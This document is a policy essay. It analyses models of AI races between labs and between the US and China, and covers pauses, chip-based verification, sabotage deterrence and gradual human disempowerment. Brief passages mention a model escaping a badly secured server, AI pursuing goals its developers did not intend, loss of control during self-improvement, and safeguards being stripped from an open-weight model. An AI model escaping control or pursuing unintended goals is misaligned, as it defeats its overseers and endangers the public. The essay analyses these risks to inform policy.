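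| Labs | Research share, fixed total danger | Chance of catastrophe | Research share, each lab adds danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | 34% | 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | 34% | 87% |

In the second version, each lab races less hard once there are more than three labs, because its chance of winning the prize makes up a smaller share of what it expects to have. The total danger still rises because more labs contribute to it.

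Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race riskier. They assume the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and that firms put more of it into speed and less into safety as their number grows. Below a critical number of firms, giving each one more resources brings AGI sooner but makes it safer. Above that number, extra resources make it more dangerous.

### A model in which extra developers reduce danger

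An earlier paper by Mattias Polborn, who also worked on that study, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts from a 1942 worry that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. If so, the danger would depend on the size of the largest bomb, and a second bomb of the same size would not add to it.

In the model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger and more likely to win, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses, so a developer that is stricter than a rival reduces its own chances of winning without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up with equally loose restrictions, at a level that depends on whichever developer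 most wants to win.

A single developer would stay within the safe range. The danger is greatest with two developers and falls with each additional one. When there are many rivals, a slightly stronger system is less likely to win, but a developer still would not survive a catastrophe.

Polborn proves this only for cases where the prize is worth no more than survival, so a loser keeps at least half of what the winner has. The table applies the paper's formula to a case where doubling a system's strength doubles its odds against each rival and the risk rises in proportion to strength.

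| Developers | Chance of catastrophe if a loser keeps 25% | If a loser keeps 50% | If a loser keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 14% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 17% | 8% | 2.1% |

When a loser keeps only 25%, adding a third developer makes the race slightly more dangerous. The loser's share matters more here than the number of developers. In a two-developer race, raising the share from 25% to 80% cuts the risk from 23% to about 5%, while leaving the share at 25% and adding eight developers cuts the risk only to 17%.

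These are the safest equilibria. It is also always an equilibrium for everyone to drop all restrictions, and this is the only equilibrium if the strongest competitor is likely enough to win. A newcomer that wants the prize more than any current competitor does would also raise the danger.

### Why the models disagree

Gan and Polborn disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Let N be the number of competitors and q the prize divided by what a loser keeps. In Polborn's model, and in Gan's version where each lab brings its own hazard, the reward for extra speed or strength is proportional to

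(N − 1)/(N² + Nq).

When q is 3, as in Gan's baseline, this is highest with three competitors in both models. The models combine the dangers differently. Gan adds up the hazards of separate labs, while Polborn counts only the hazard from the most reckless developer.

The better assumption depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If every company's models share a flaw that appears at a certain level of capability, a tenth model at that level adds little danger. If a catastrophe requires a particular lapse, such as a model escaping from a badly secured server, each additional company adds another chance of one. The Hugging Face breach looks more like this kind of lapse. Both kinds of catastrophe are plausible, so another developer at the frontier probably does add danger, though perhaps less than Gan's figures imply.

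Competition could also improve safety if customers chose safer products, a possibility these models leave out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies companies that build products on another company's model. Competing on safety makes them invest more in it, but stronger competition also reduces their profits, and total safety investment can fall. In any case, customers are a small part of the population a catastrophe would harm.

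### If every lab published its findings at once

The number of labs stops mattering in Gan's model if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. The labs then share one frontier and finish together. A lab that does more research helps its rivals as much as itself, so it can't improve its chance of winning.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. When labs share a frontier, one lab's extra research changes the finishing date and the total hazard in the same proportion. Each lab therefore makes the same trade-off between them as it would under a common rule, and the labs settle at the same 0.06% of compute and 6% chance of catastrophe.

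The losers gain only safety from this. One lab still wins the prize, effectively at random, and each loser still has a quarter of what the winner has.

Real releases fall well short of this ideal. A lab that delays publication keeps a lead for that long. With Gan's numbers, a six-month lead over two tied rivals raises its chance of winning from 33% to 44%. A lab can also keep some research private, which again gives it a reason to hurry. A lab that published alone would just help its rivals, so a law would probably have to require all labs to publish.

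If American labs published everything and Chinese labs did not, the Chinese labs could use American research while keeping their own advances secret. Sharing research only among American labs would require a way to keep foreigners from getting it. Publication could also make it easier for people to misuse AI deliberately, a risk not included in Gan's hazard, which covers AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

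### What downloadable models give to those behind

A company that releases an open-weight model can still keep the methods behind it secret. Releasing the model does less to stop a race than publishing every finding, but it gives others something they can use. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models has grown faster than the number of closed ones, and the performance gap between the two has shrunk.

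American companies already rely on Chinese models of this kind. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and neither company paid the developers.

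A downloaded model gives these companies a share of AI's value that doesn't depend on a winner keeping its promise. The developer can't take back the copy, even if it stops releasing models or goes bankrupt. But the copy will fall behind newer systems, and its owner has no claim on the next one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, notes that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could replace most of the others more easily.

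Airbnb and DoorDash never tried to build frontier AI, so Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool and also uses Chinese models, is a clearer example of the benefit to a lagging developer. It can compete for programmers' business without paying to train every model from scratch. But neither the model nor the tool gives Anysphere a share of the prize if another company builds far more capable AI.

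Free models could slow the race by reducing what a winner can charge. If they cut the prize in Gan's baseline from 3 to 1 and left each lab's business at 1, a loser would have half as much as the winner, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If they also cut each lab's business by two thirds, the race would be as fast as in the baseline.

Misuse is the main drawback, and it mostly harms people outside the race. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model made by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars in compute. An American competitor judged that model about as capable of building complete cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee also cites public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks this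 autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

The two Republican chairmen behind the report want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Their account of Beijing's motives deserves some caution. The figures on US companies' use of Chinese models are stronger evidence because they come from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their dependence.

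### The charge that slowdowns protect the leaders

Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals for pacing AI development all benefit Anthropic, because they would make other companies adopt testing and audits that Anthropic already has, and rivals would bear most of the new costs. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, since evaluators paid much less than the company's staff may hope to get a job there.

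Licences and audits could shut out small companies even if nobody intended it. A $20 million audit would hardly matter to a trillion-dollar company but could close a start-up with $40 million in the bank.

Lawmakers can answer this objection by exempting smaller developers from the heaviest duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, reserves duties such as publishing a safety framework for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers that train such models but earn less have lighter duties. This spares start-ups most of the cost, but a well-funded company with little revenue could build something dangerous under the lighter rules.

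Leading companies' support for regulation is weak evidence of who is right. By Gan's formulas, a common rule leaves each lab's chance of winning unchanged but more than triples its expected value, because the lab is much more likely to survive. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company can therefore support a slowdown out of self-interest without wanting to shut anyone out.

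Outcomes after a rule takes effect would be better evidence. If the critics are right, start-ups near the threshold should find it harder to raise money or should sell themselves to larger rivals, and the leaders' profit margins should rise without much improvement in safety. If the supporters are right, serious incidents should become rarer while laggards stay about as close to the leaders as before. Evidence from SB 53 can't settle the argument about slowdowns, because the law took effect only in January 2026 and doesn't limit the pace of AI development.

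Leaders could also show good faith by accepting terms that disadvantage only them, such as a ban on buying rivals during a slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is slight evidence against the critics, since no rival had to match it.

### Mergers, antitrust enforcement and access to chips

The table compares ways of changing the market, starting from Gan's three labs and 75% chance of catastrophe.

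| Measure | Chance of catastrophe | Effect on laggards |
|---|---|---|
| A merger leaves two labs | 53% | The absorbed lab's owners may get shares, but others have fewer options |
| Three labs remain, but regulators cut the prize from 3 to 1 | 49% | A loser has half as much as the winner, up from a quarter |
| Public chips bring a fourth lab to the frontier | 81–83% | One more company can win |
| Public chips only run and adapt existing models | 75% | Small developers can build products |

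The figure for a merger is probably too optimistic. Gan compares industries with different numbers of labs, so going from three labs to two also removes the third lab's chips, whereas a merged company would keep both sets. The merged company would have less reason to hurry with only one rival left, but if it still spent half of its chips on capability research, it would finish the takeoff in about 14 months instead of 18. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more favorable to mergers, because in it fewer firms put a larger share of the same total resources into safety.

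*Should there be just one western AGI project?* considers merging all the Western developers. They would no longer race one another, and a single project might be easier to protect from spies. But the effect on the race with China is unclear, since the United States might speed up or slow down and China might speed up in response. No Western rival would remain to check the project's power, so everyone else's share would depend on who owned and controlled it.

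Companies can work together on safety without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. Joint research wouldn't reduce the number of competitors, but it wouldn't limit their speed either. In Gan's model, a faster race would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

Antitrust authorities usually try to preserve competitors, but in Gan's model, preserving competitors keeps the race dangerous. They could do more for safety by limiting what a winner can take, for instance by stopping it from using its AI to force rivals out of other markets. In the table, this reduces the danger slightly more than a merger does, and it keeps all three companies in business. It would work only if the labs believed beforehand that regulators could still restrain the winner.

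The effect of guaranteed access to chips depends on what developers may do with them. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. If small companies used the cluster to adapt existing models or study safety, it would help them without adding a competitor at the frontier. A cluster large enough to train frontier models would give a developer that had fallen behind a real chance of winning, but would probably make the race more dangerous.

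A new competitor at the frontier could still reduce the danger if it were unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project built to put safety before speed can sometimes improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more cautious.

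## Bargains between leading and lagging countries

A country can regulate its own AI companies, but it has to bargain with a foreign rival. No court could enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so it would last only while both governments preferred it to racing.

### When the leader would sign

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a security processor built into AI chips. It could prove what a chip had done or block uses that an agreement forbids. They also work out when two great powers would accept limits of this kind. A country does better under the agreement if

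W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

Here W is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and q is the country's chance of winning if it races. Cooperating is worth 1, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for W and 10% for d. With those numbers, a country should sign if its chance of winning is below 74%.

A leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement, so it stays out. The laggard, with the other 20%, expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could make a concession and still do better than by racing. If it gives up 0.1 of its benefit, the leader gets 1.1 and signs, while the laggard keeps 0.9. Any concession between 0.08 and 0.73 leaves both better off than racing, provided that what the laggard gives up is worth as much to the leader.

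Changing the leader's mind about the danger could work as well as a concession. With an 80% chance of winning, it would sign an equal agreement if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Above a third, it would sign even if it were certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie give a higher limit, but a third is what their inequality implies.)

The value of zero for losing seems too low, since most governments would presumably prefer foreign domination to extinction. Aarne and Petrie accept that a higher value would make racing more tempting. The next table extends their example by giving the loser 0.5.

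| What the loser has | Leader expects from racing | Laggard expects from racing | Concession the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.5, at no cost to the winner | 1.17 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 0.5, paid by the winner | 0.81 | 0.54 | None |

Making losing less painful without taking anything from the winner makes an agreement harder to reach, because both countries have less to fear from racing. If the winner must share its gains with the loser, the leader finds racing less attractive and signs the agreement. But a selfish leader wouldn't volunteer to share. Even if sharing removed all risk of catastrophe, the leader's expected payoff from racing would be only 0.9, compared with 1.08 without sharing.

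These figures are also for an agreement that treats both countries equally. An agreement that froze their positions might be worth 1.75 to the leader and 0.25 to the laggard. The laggard, rather than the leader, would then prefer to race, and the leader would have to offer it something to agree.

### What each side can offer

A leading country can share benefits or power with a lagging one. Benefits such as money, new medicines, help with cyber defence and supervised use of its best models leave the balance of power between the two countries roughly as it was. The leading country shares power when it changes that balance, for example by handing over a frontier model's files or giving the other country a veto over new training runs.

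Supervised access is easy to adjust. The leader could provide a model one generation old, limit how fast it runs, filter its answers or offer only a specialised medical system. It could also cut off access at any time, which makes the offer safer for the leader but less valuable to the laggard. A government that had to close its own frontier programme would probably want something the leader couldn't take back, since it would have good reason to doubt that the leader would keep its promises after winning.

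In return, the laggard can offer to slow down, admit inspectors and stop taking the leader's work. The last could be worth a lot to the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's knowledge would raise that to about 15 months. The 81% follows from Gan's assumptions, though, and nobody has measured it for China.

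A country that expects a reward for slowing down has a reason to speed up first, so that its restraint is worth more. Technology shared as part of a bargain can also help the recipient compete. The American Atoms for Peace programme spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s and may have helped some countries move towards building nuclear weapons.

A joint project would replace the national programmes with one that the members own together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals of this kind. One would let only a joint laboratory train models with more than 10^23 computing operations, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25. Another would create a multinational consortium for all training above 10^24 operations. The members would no longer race to build the most capable system, but they might compete for control of the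 project. A lagging country would gain security only if it had a say in how the members used the results.

Countries could also make trade depend on safety. Under one proposal in the same review, an international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Certified countries could then refuse to buy products made with AI from uncertified ones, or refuse to sell them chips. This would give a lagging country a commercial reason to join even if it doubts the danger. It would put much less pressure on China, which is a large market and makes some of its own chips.

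*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would both give up a lot. They would lead a council that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and supervised those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let people build stronger models within the limit.

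Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty. In exchange, it would no longer have to fear China overtaking it during a pause, which they think could happen after about six months if the United States paused alone. Even a pause by both countries might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. The treaty would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Countries with nothing to bargain with would have to accept whatever terms the two powers set.

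Aarne and Petrie describe a stronger form of power sharing. The chips' permission to run could expire regularly unless several major countries all renewed it, so any one of them could halt frontier development everywhere. A lagging country could use its veto to insist on a fair division of the benefits. But countries could also use the power to block renewal for blackmail. If renewal needed two votes out of three, two countries could refuse to renew until the third gave in.

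### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A lagging country with nothing attractive to offer may still be able to damage the leader's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers already deter one another in this way. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI could expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

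The rivals would start with spying and then move to secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, they could openly attack the power or cooling systems of the leader's data centre, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage.

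Aarne and Petrie see the threat as a way to obtain inspections. A leader that wants to run ordinary AI services without interference has a reason to show its rivals that it isn't building anything more dangerous. In their example, the threat would also push the leader into an agreement if it cut the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 70%, because racing would then be worth only 0.95.

Threats can have the same effect by making the world more dangerous. If the leader's chance of winning stayed at 80% but the possibility of war raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, racing would be worth 0.96, and the leader would again sign. The leader may not care which reason persuades it, but threats expose everyone else to the higher risk until it signs.

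Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think sabotage could buy time but worry about how it might fail. A leading project could use its own AI systems to find and repair security holes. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles might be the only threat left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous training run was under way. Deterrence also requires both sides to know what will provoke an attack, but AI has no obvious trigger equivalent to a missile launch.

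The threat would also weaken over time. Better algorithms and chips let developers build a given model with less equipment, so rivals would eventually have no large data centre to target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether governments should try this kind of deterrence, partly because an unrestrained race could also lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary. The best use of the standoff is probably to get inspectors admitted, so that neither side has to guess what the other is building.

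### Checking chips without trusting their maker

Inspectors must be able to trust the equipment they rely on. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs disagree. Neither bloc could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to cheat. Inspectors could also take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

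The processors could report violations or prevent them. If they only report, each country can respond quickly when the other cheats, so neither gains much of a head start. But both still have all the chips they need to race, and could suddenly do so if the agreement collapsed. Processors that block forbidden training avoid this danger as long as they work. If one country found a way around the block, however, its rival's chips would still be restricted, and the cheating country could get much further ahead.

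### Why time runs out during a pause

A joint pause freezes the gap between two countries' best models, but the countries' compute keeps growing, so the later a follower starts cheating, the faster it can close the gap. In Gan's model, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but one that starts two years later needs less than six.

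The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. Gan puts illustrative values on each outcome. Pausing is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A follower that cheats gets 3.2 if the leader doesn't respond in time, but only 1 if it does. The follower no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

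Inspections cost more as the available time shrinks, because inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance at 32%. Neither country will pay more for them than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
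| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

At month 18.9, the burden of deterring cheating equals the gain from not racing. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but both would rather race than bear that burden.

Several measures could make the agreement last longer. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last until month 31.8. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would make a pause safer and therefore worth more, extending the limit to month 25.5. A quick response also matters, because needing two months to restart brings the limit forward to month 10.9. The limit also comes sooner if compute doubles every three months instead of six, which suggests that an agreement should limit chip purchases as well as training.

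Rivals have less time for an agreement when they are more alike. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it could close a six-month lag in 4.4 months, and the agreement would fail from the start at Gan's baseline cost. Export controls that keep China short of chips could therefore make an agreement easier to police, but they also give China a reason to distrust the country proposing it.

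In Gan's example, before costs, a country that wins control receives a value of 5 if it survives, and the loser receives 1. The table shows the results of Gan's formulas when some of the winner's value is moved to the loser.

| Winner has | Loser has | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 19 months |
| 4.75 | 1.25 | About 27 months |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | It fails at once |
| 4.1 | 1.9 | Cheating no longer pays |

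A slightly larger share makes cheating less tempting and extends the pause. In the third row, though, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to let it win than to restart a dangerous race. The rival would know this and cheat. A moderately generous promise to share could therefore undermine an agreement that depends on retaliation. With the very generous share in the last row, the winner gains so little from control that neither country needs to threaten the other.

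High danger has a similar effect. When Gan uses the scenario's estimate of an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can then last from about month 6 to month 10. If the danger is much lower, the countries gain less by pausing and will spend almost nothing on monitoring.

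These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring for illustration. Gan also assumed that a follower wins something decisive by passing the leader's frozen position. If all that mattered were reaching the most advanced AI first, the follower would gain little by cheating, because in the model a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still get there first.

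The possible benefit of a joint pause is large but uncertain. By Gan's figures, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can make the other's programme safe. If both programmes run to completion regardless, the chance is still 79%.

Agreements also need a way to end. Finke suggests a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would decide the conditions under which development can safely resume. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The period would have to end before the existing monitoring became inadequate, or the countries would have to strengthen that monitoring along the way.

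### The case for racing anyway

A government may accept that AI is dangerous and still decide to race, because it fears a rival's victory more than the added risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

Suppose that racing gives a country a 20% chance of catastrophe and, if no catastrophe happens, an 80% chance of winning. If it holds back while its rival races, these chances fall to 10% and 20%. If winning is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, the country expects 0.64 from racing and 0.18 from holding back. If losing is worth 0.5, it still prefers racing, by 0.72 to 0.54. It does better by holding back only if losing is worth more than about 0.82.

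Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. These supporters also expect AI to start improving itself quickly, which could turn a small lead into a permanent one.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, work out when two countries would be trapped in such a race. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

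(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. The table shows one country's expected payoff when x is 20% and c is 15.

| Winner and loser get | Both hold back | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 69 | 21 | 45 |
| 80 and 40 | 60 | 57 | 33 | 45 |

In the first row, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. Moving 20 from the winner to the loser turns this prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country does better to hold back if its rival does too. In this model, a larger loser's share still leaves a country better off accelerating when its rival accelerates, unless winning loses its advantage completely, because one country's acceleration already does all the damage to both. Abraham and colleagues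 accept that this would change if a second reckless country added to the danger.

They also consider a race that lasts several rounds, in which AGI may arrive at any time. Suppose that in the first row's game, each country also earns 2 in every round without AGI if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 if it accelerates alone. By their formula, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to make both countries hold back if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 70%. Agreements may therefore be hardest to keep when AGI is likely to arrive soon, which is when they matter most.

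### Whether winning would bring domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept much of the case for racing but question how much the winner would gain. An AI only slightly better than its rivals might not let its owner control the world, even if one far ahead of them might. The outcome of a war also depends on how many drones and other weapons a country can build, and factories may not speed up as quickly as software. A lagging country could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres.

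An AI that improved itself very quickly might overcome these obstacles, but the leader would then be more likely to lose control of it, and if that happened no country would have won. If this is right, losing to a human rival is less terrible than supporters of racing assume. Losing should then have a higher value in the earlier calculation, although that value would have to be very high before the country held back against a rival that was certain to race.

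Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign illustrative payoffs to each outcome. In the usual picture, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They lower the 2 to 1 because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think, and the 4 to 3 because winning may not bring domination. Even then, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

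Their conclusion therefore depends on the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify the increase by the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war. With this change, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The numbers aren't meant as estimates, but the argument holds only if cooperation is worth clearly more than winning alone.

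They add that a country that races may provoke its rival to race too. In 2025, they didn't think a true race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and companies were still publishing many of their best models. That view is harder to hold now that so many employees of the leading companies have described intense pressure on countries as well as firms. But the warning applies whether or not a race had begun, because a government that announces it must win gives its rival evidence that restraint would go unrewarded.

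### American and Chinese talks since September 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety, but they have not agreed to limit AI. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks would also serve US security, because Washington could learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

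On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Experts told Lim and Kok that the countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, though mistrust remained an obstacle.

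Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, approved a channel for AI incidents later that week, during Xi's state visit to the United States. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

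The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. The White House said both leaders had adopted Trump's term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

A channel for incidents could prevent the mistakes that make sabotage so dangerous, since a government that saw something alarming could ask about it before attacking. It would do little to reveal a secret training run, because a cheating country would not report itself. Neither government's announcement mentions inspectors or a limit on training.

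Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on 19 November that Trump had rejected global rules for AI while Xi called for countries to work together on safety. In Aarne and Petrie's terms, this is roughly what one would expect from a leading country that thinks it will probably win and a lagging one that has more to gain from a deal. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that China gives up nothing by calling for cooperation while the United States refuses. An offer to admit inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much better evidence that Beijing wants an agreement.

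## How continued competition could displace people after the race

The race to build the most capable AI could end with an agreement between the United States and China or a clear win by either side. But companies would still compete for customers and governments for power, using AI systems that could take over most human work. Even if the losing side kept a good share of the gains, it might then lose that share to faster-growing rivals. People who took no part in the race could lose the wages and political influence they have today.

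### How competition decides what survives

Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Assadi uses this history in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* to introduce what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

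The same thing can happen whenever people value something that doesn't help them compete. If one company stops having a person review each decision, it can work faster than its rivals, which then have to do the same or shrink, even if nobody wants that result. Earlier versions of this argument appear in Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) and *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the blogger Scott Alexander.

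AI could speed up this process because its owners can copy and modify it easily. Assadi imagines digital minds that evolve to focus better on their jobs, or to be more afraid of doing them badly. In an extreme case that he credits to Bostrom, they lose conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete, and the economy keeps growing with nobody left to enjoy it.

The economist Robin Hanson has applied the argument to settlers spreading through space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) expects these settlers to spend almost nothing on luxuries, because any who did would have fallen behind. He also expects those slightly behind the front to take bigger gambles, because the ones who gave up easily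 will have disappeared from the frontier. They gamble as a result of selection, not by calculation as laggards do in the race models.

Hanson describes a world a million years from now, and many uncompetitive habits survive today. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. He suspects that societies may not always be free to keep such habits. They can keep them now because most people live well above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for any one set of practices to take over. Both conditions could end, but probably not soon, so the selection argument applies more to the distant future than to the first decades after a race.

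### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Over a few decades, the damage depends on how much faster some competitors grow than others. Suppose people outside the AI industry own 1% of the world's capital and all capital earns 25% a year. They spend 15% of their capital on living expenses each year, so it grows by 10% a year, while their rivals reinvest everything. The last column assumes that the price of land rises as fast as the world's total wealth.

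| Years | Their wealth | Their share of all capital | Land they could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 100 acres |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.28% | 28 acres |
| 20 | 6.7 | 0.08% | 8 acres |
| 30 | 17.4 | 0.02% | 2 acres |

After 20 years, they can buy 6.7 times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed, but less than a tenth as much land. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute. If the people in the example had to buy 10 acres to feed and house themselves, they could no longer afford the land by year 20.

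The same growth rates would undermine a promise to share the prize. A losing country that started with 40% of all capital would have about 34% after two years and 5% after 20. In the earlier two-developer game, pacing was the better choice only if the loser could expect at least about 36 of the 100. A country that cared about its future share of world power would therefore have a strong reason to race, even if it trusted the winner to keep that promise.

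Owners can avoid most of this loss by spending less. If the people in the table spent 1% of their capital a year instead of 15%, they would still have 0.85% of all capital after 20 years and would be 74 times as rich as when they started. Assadi similarly suggests that groups with uncompetitive values could compete hard at first and pursue those values once they were safe from rivals. But this works only for people who can live on 1% of their capital a year and earn the same return as everyone else, and a clerk with a small savings account can do neither.

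### Why companies and governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. People can make deliberate demands by voting and shopping, but they are also protected, less visibly, by the need for their work. If AI does that work instead, this protection weakens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

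For more than a century, about 60% of output in the United States has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies therefore sell mostly to people who earn their money by working. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves on wages, payroll taxes and the cost of following safety rules, and it can run as many copies of a good AI worker as its computing power allows, so its competitors have to do the same. Students may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, leaving employers with fewer skilled people and another reason to automate.

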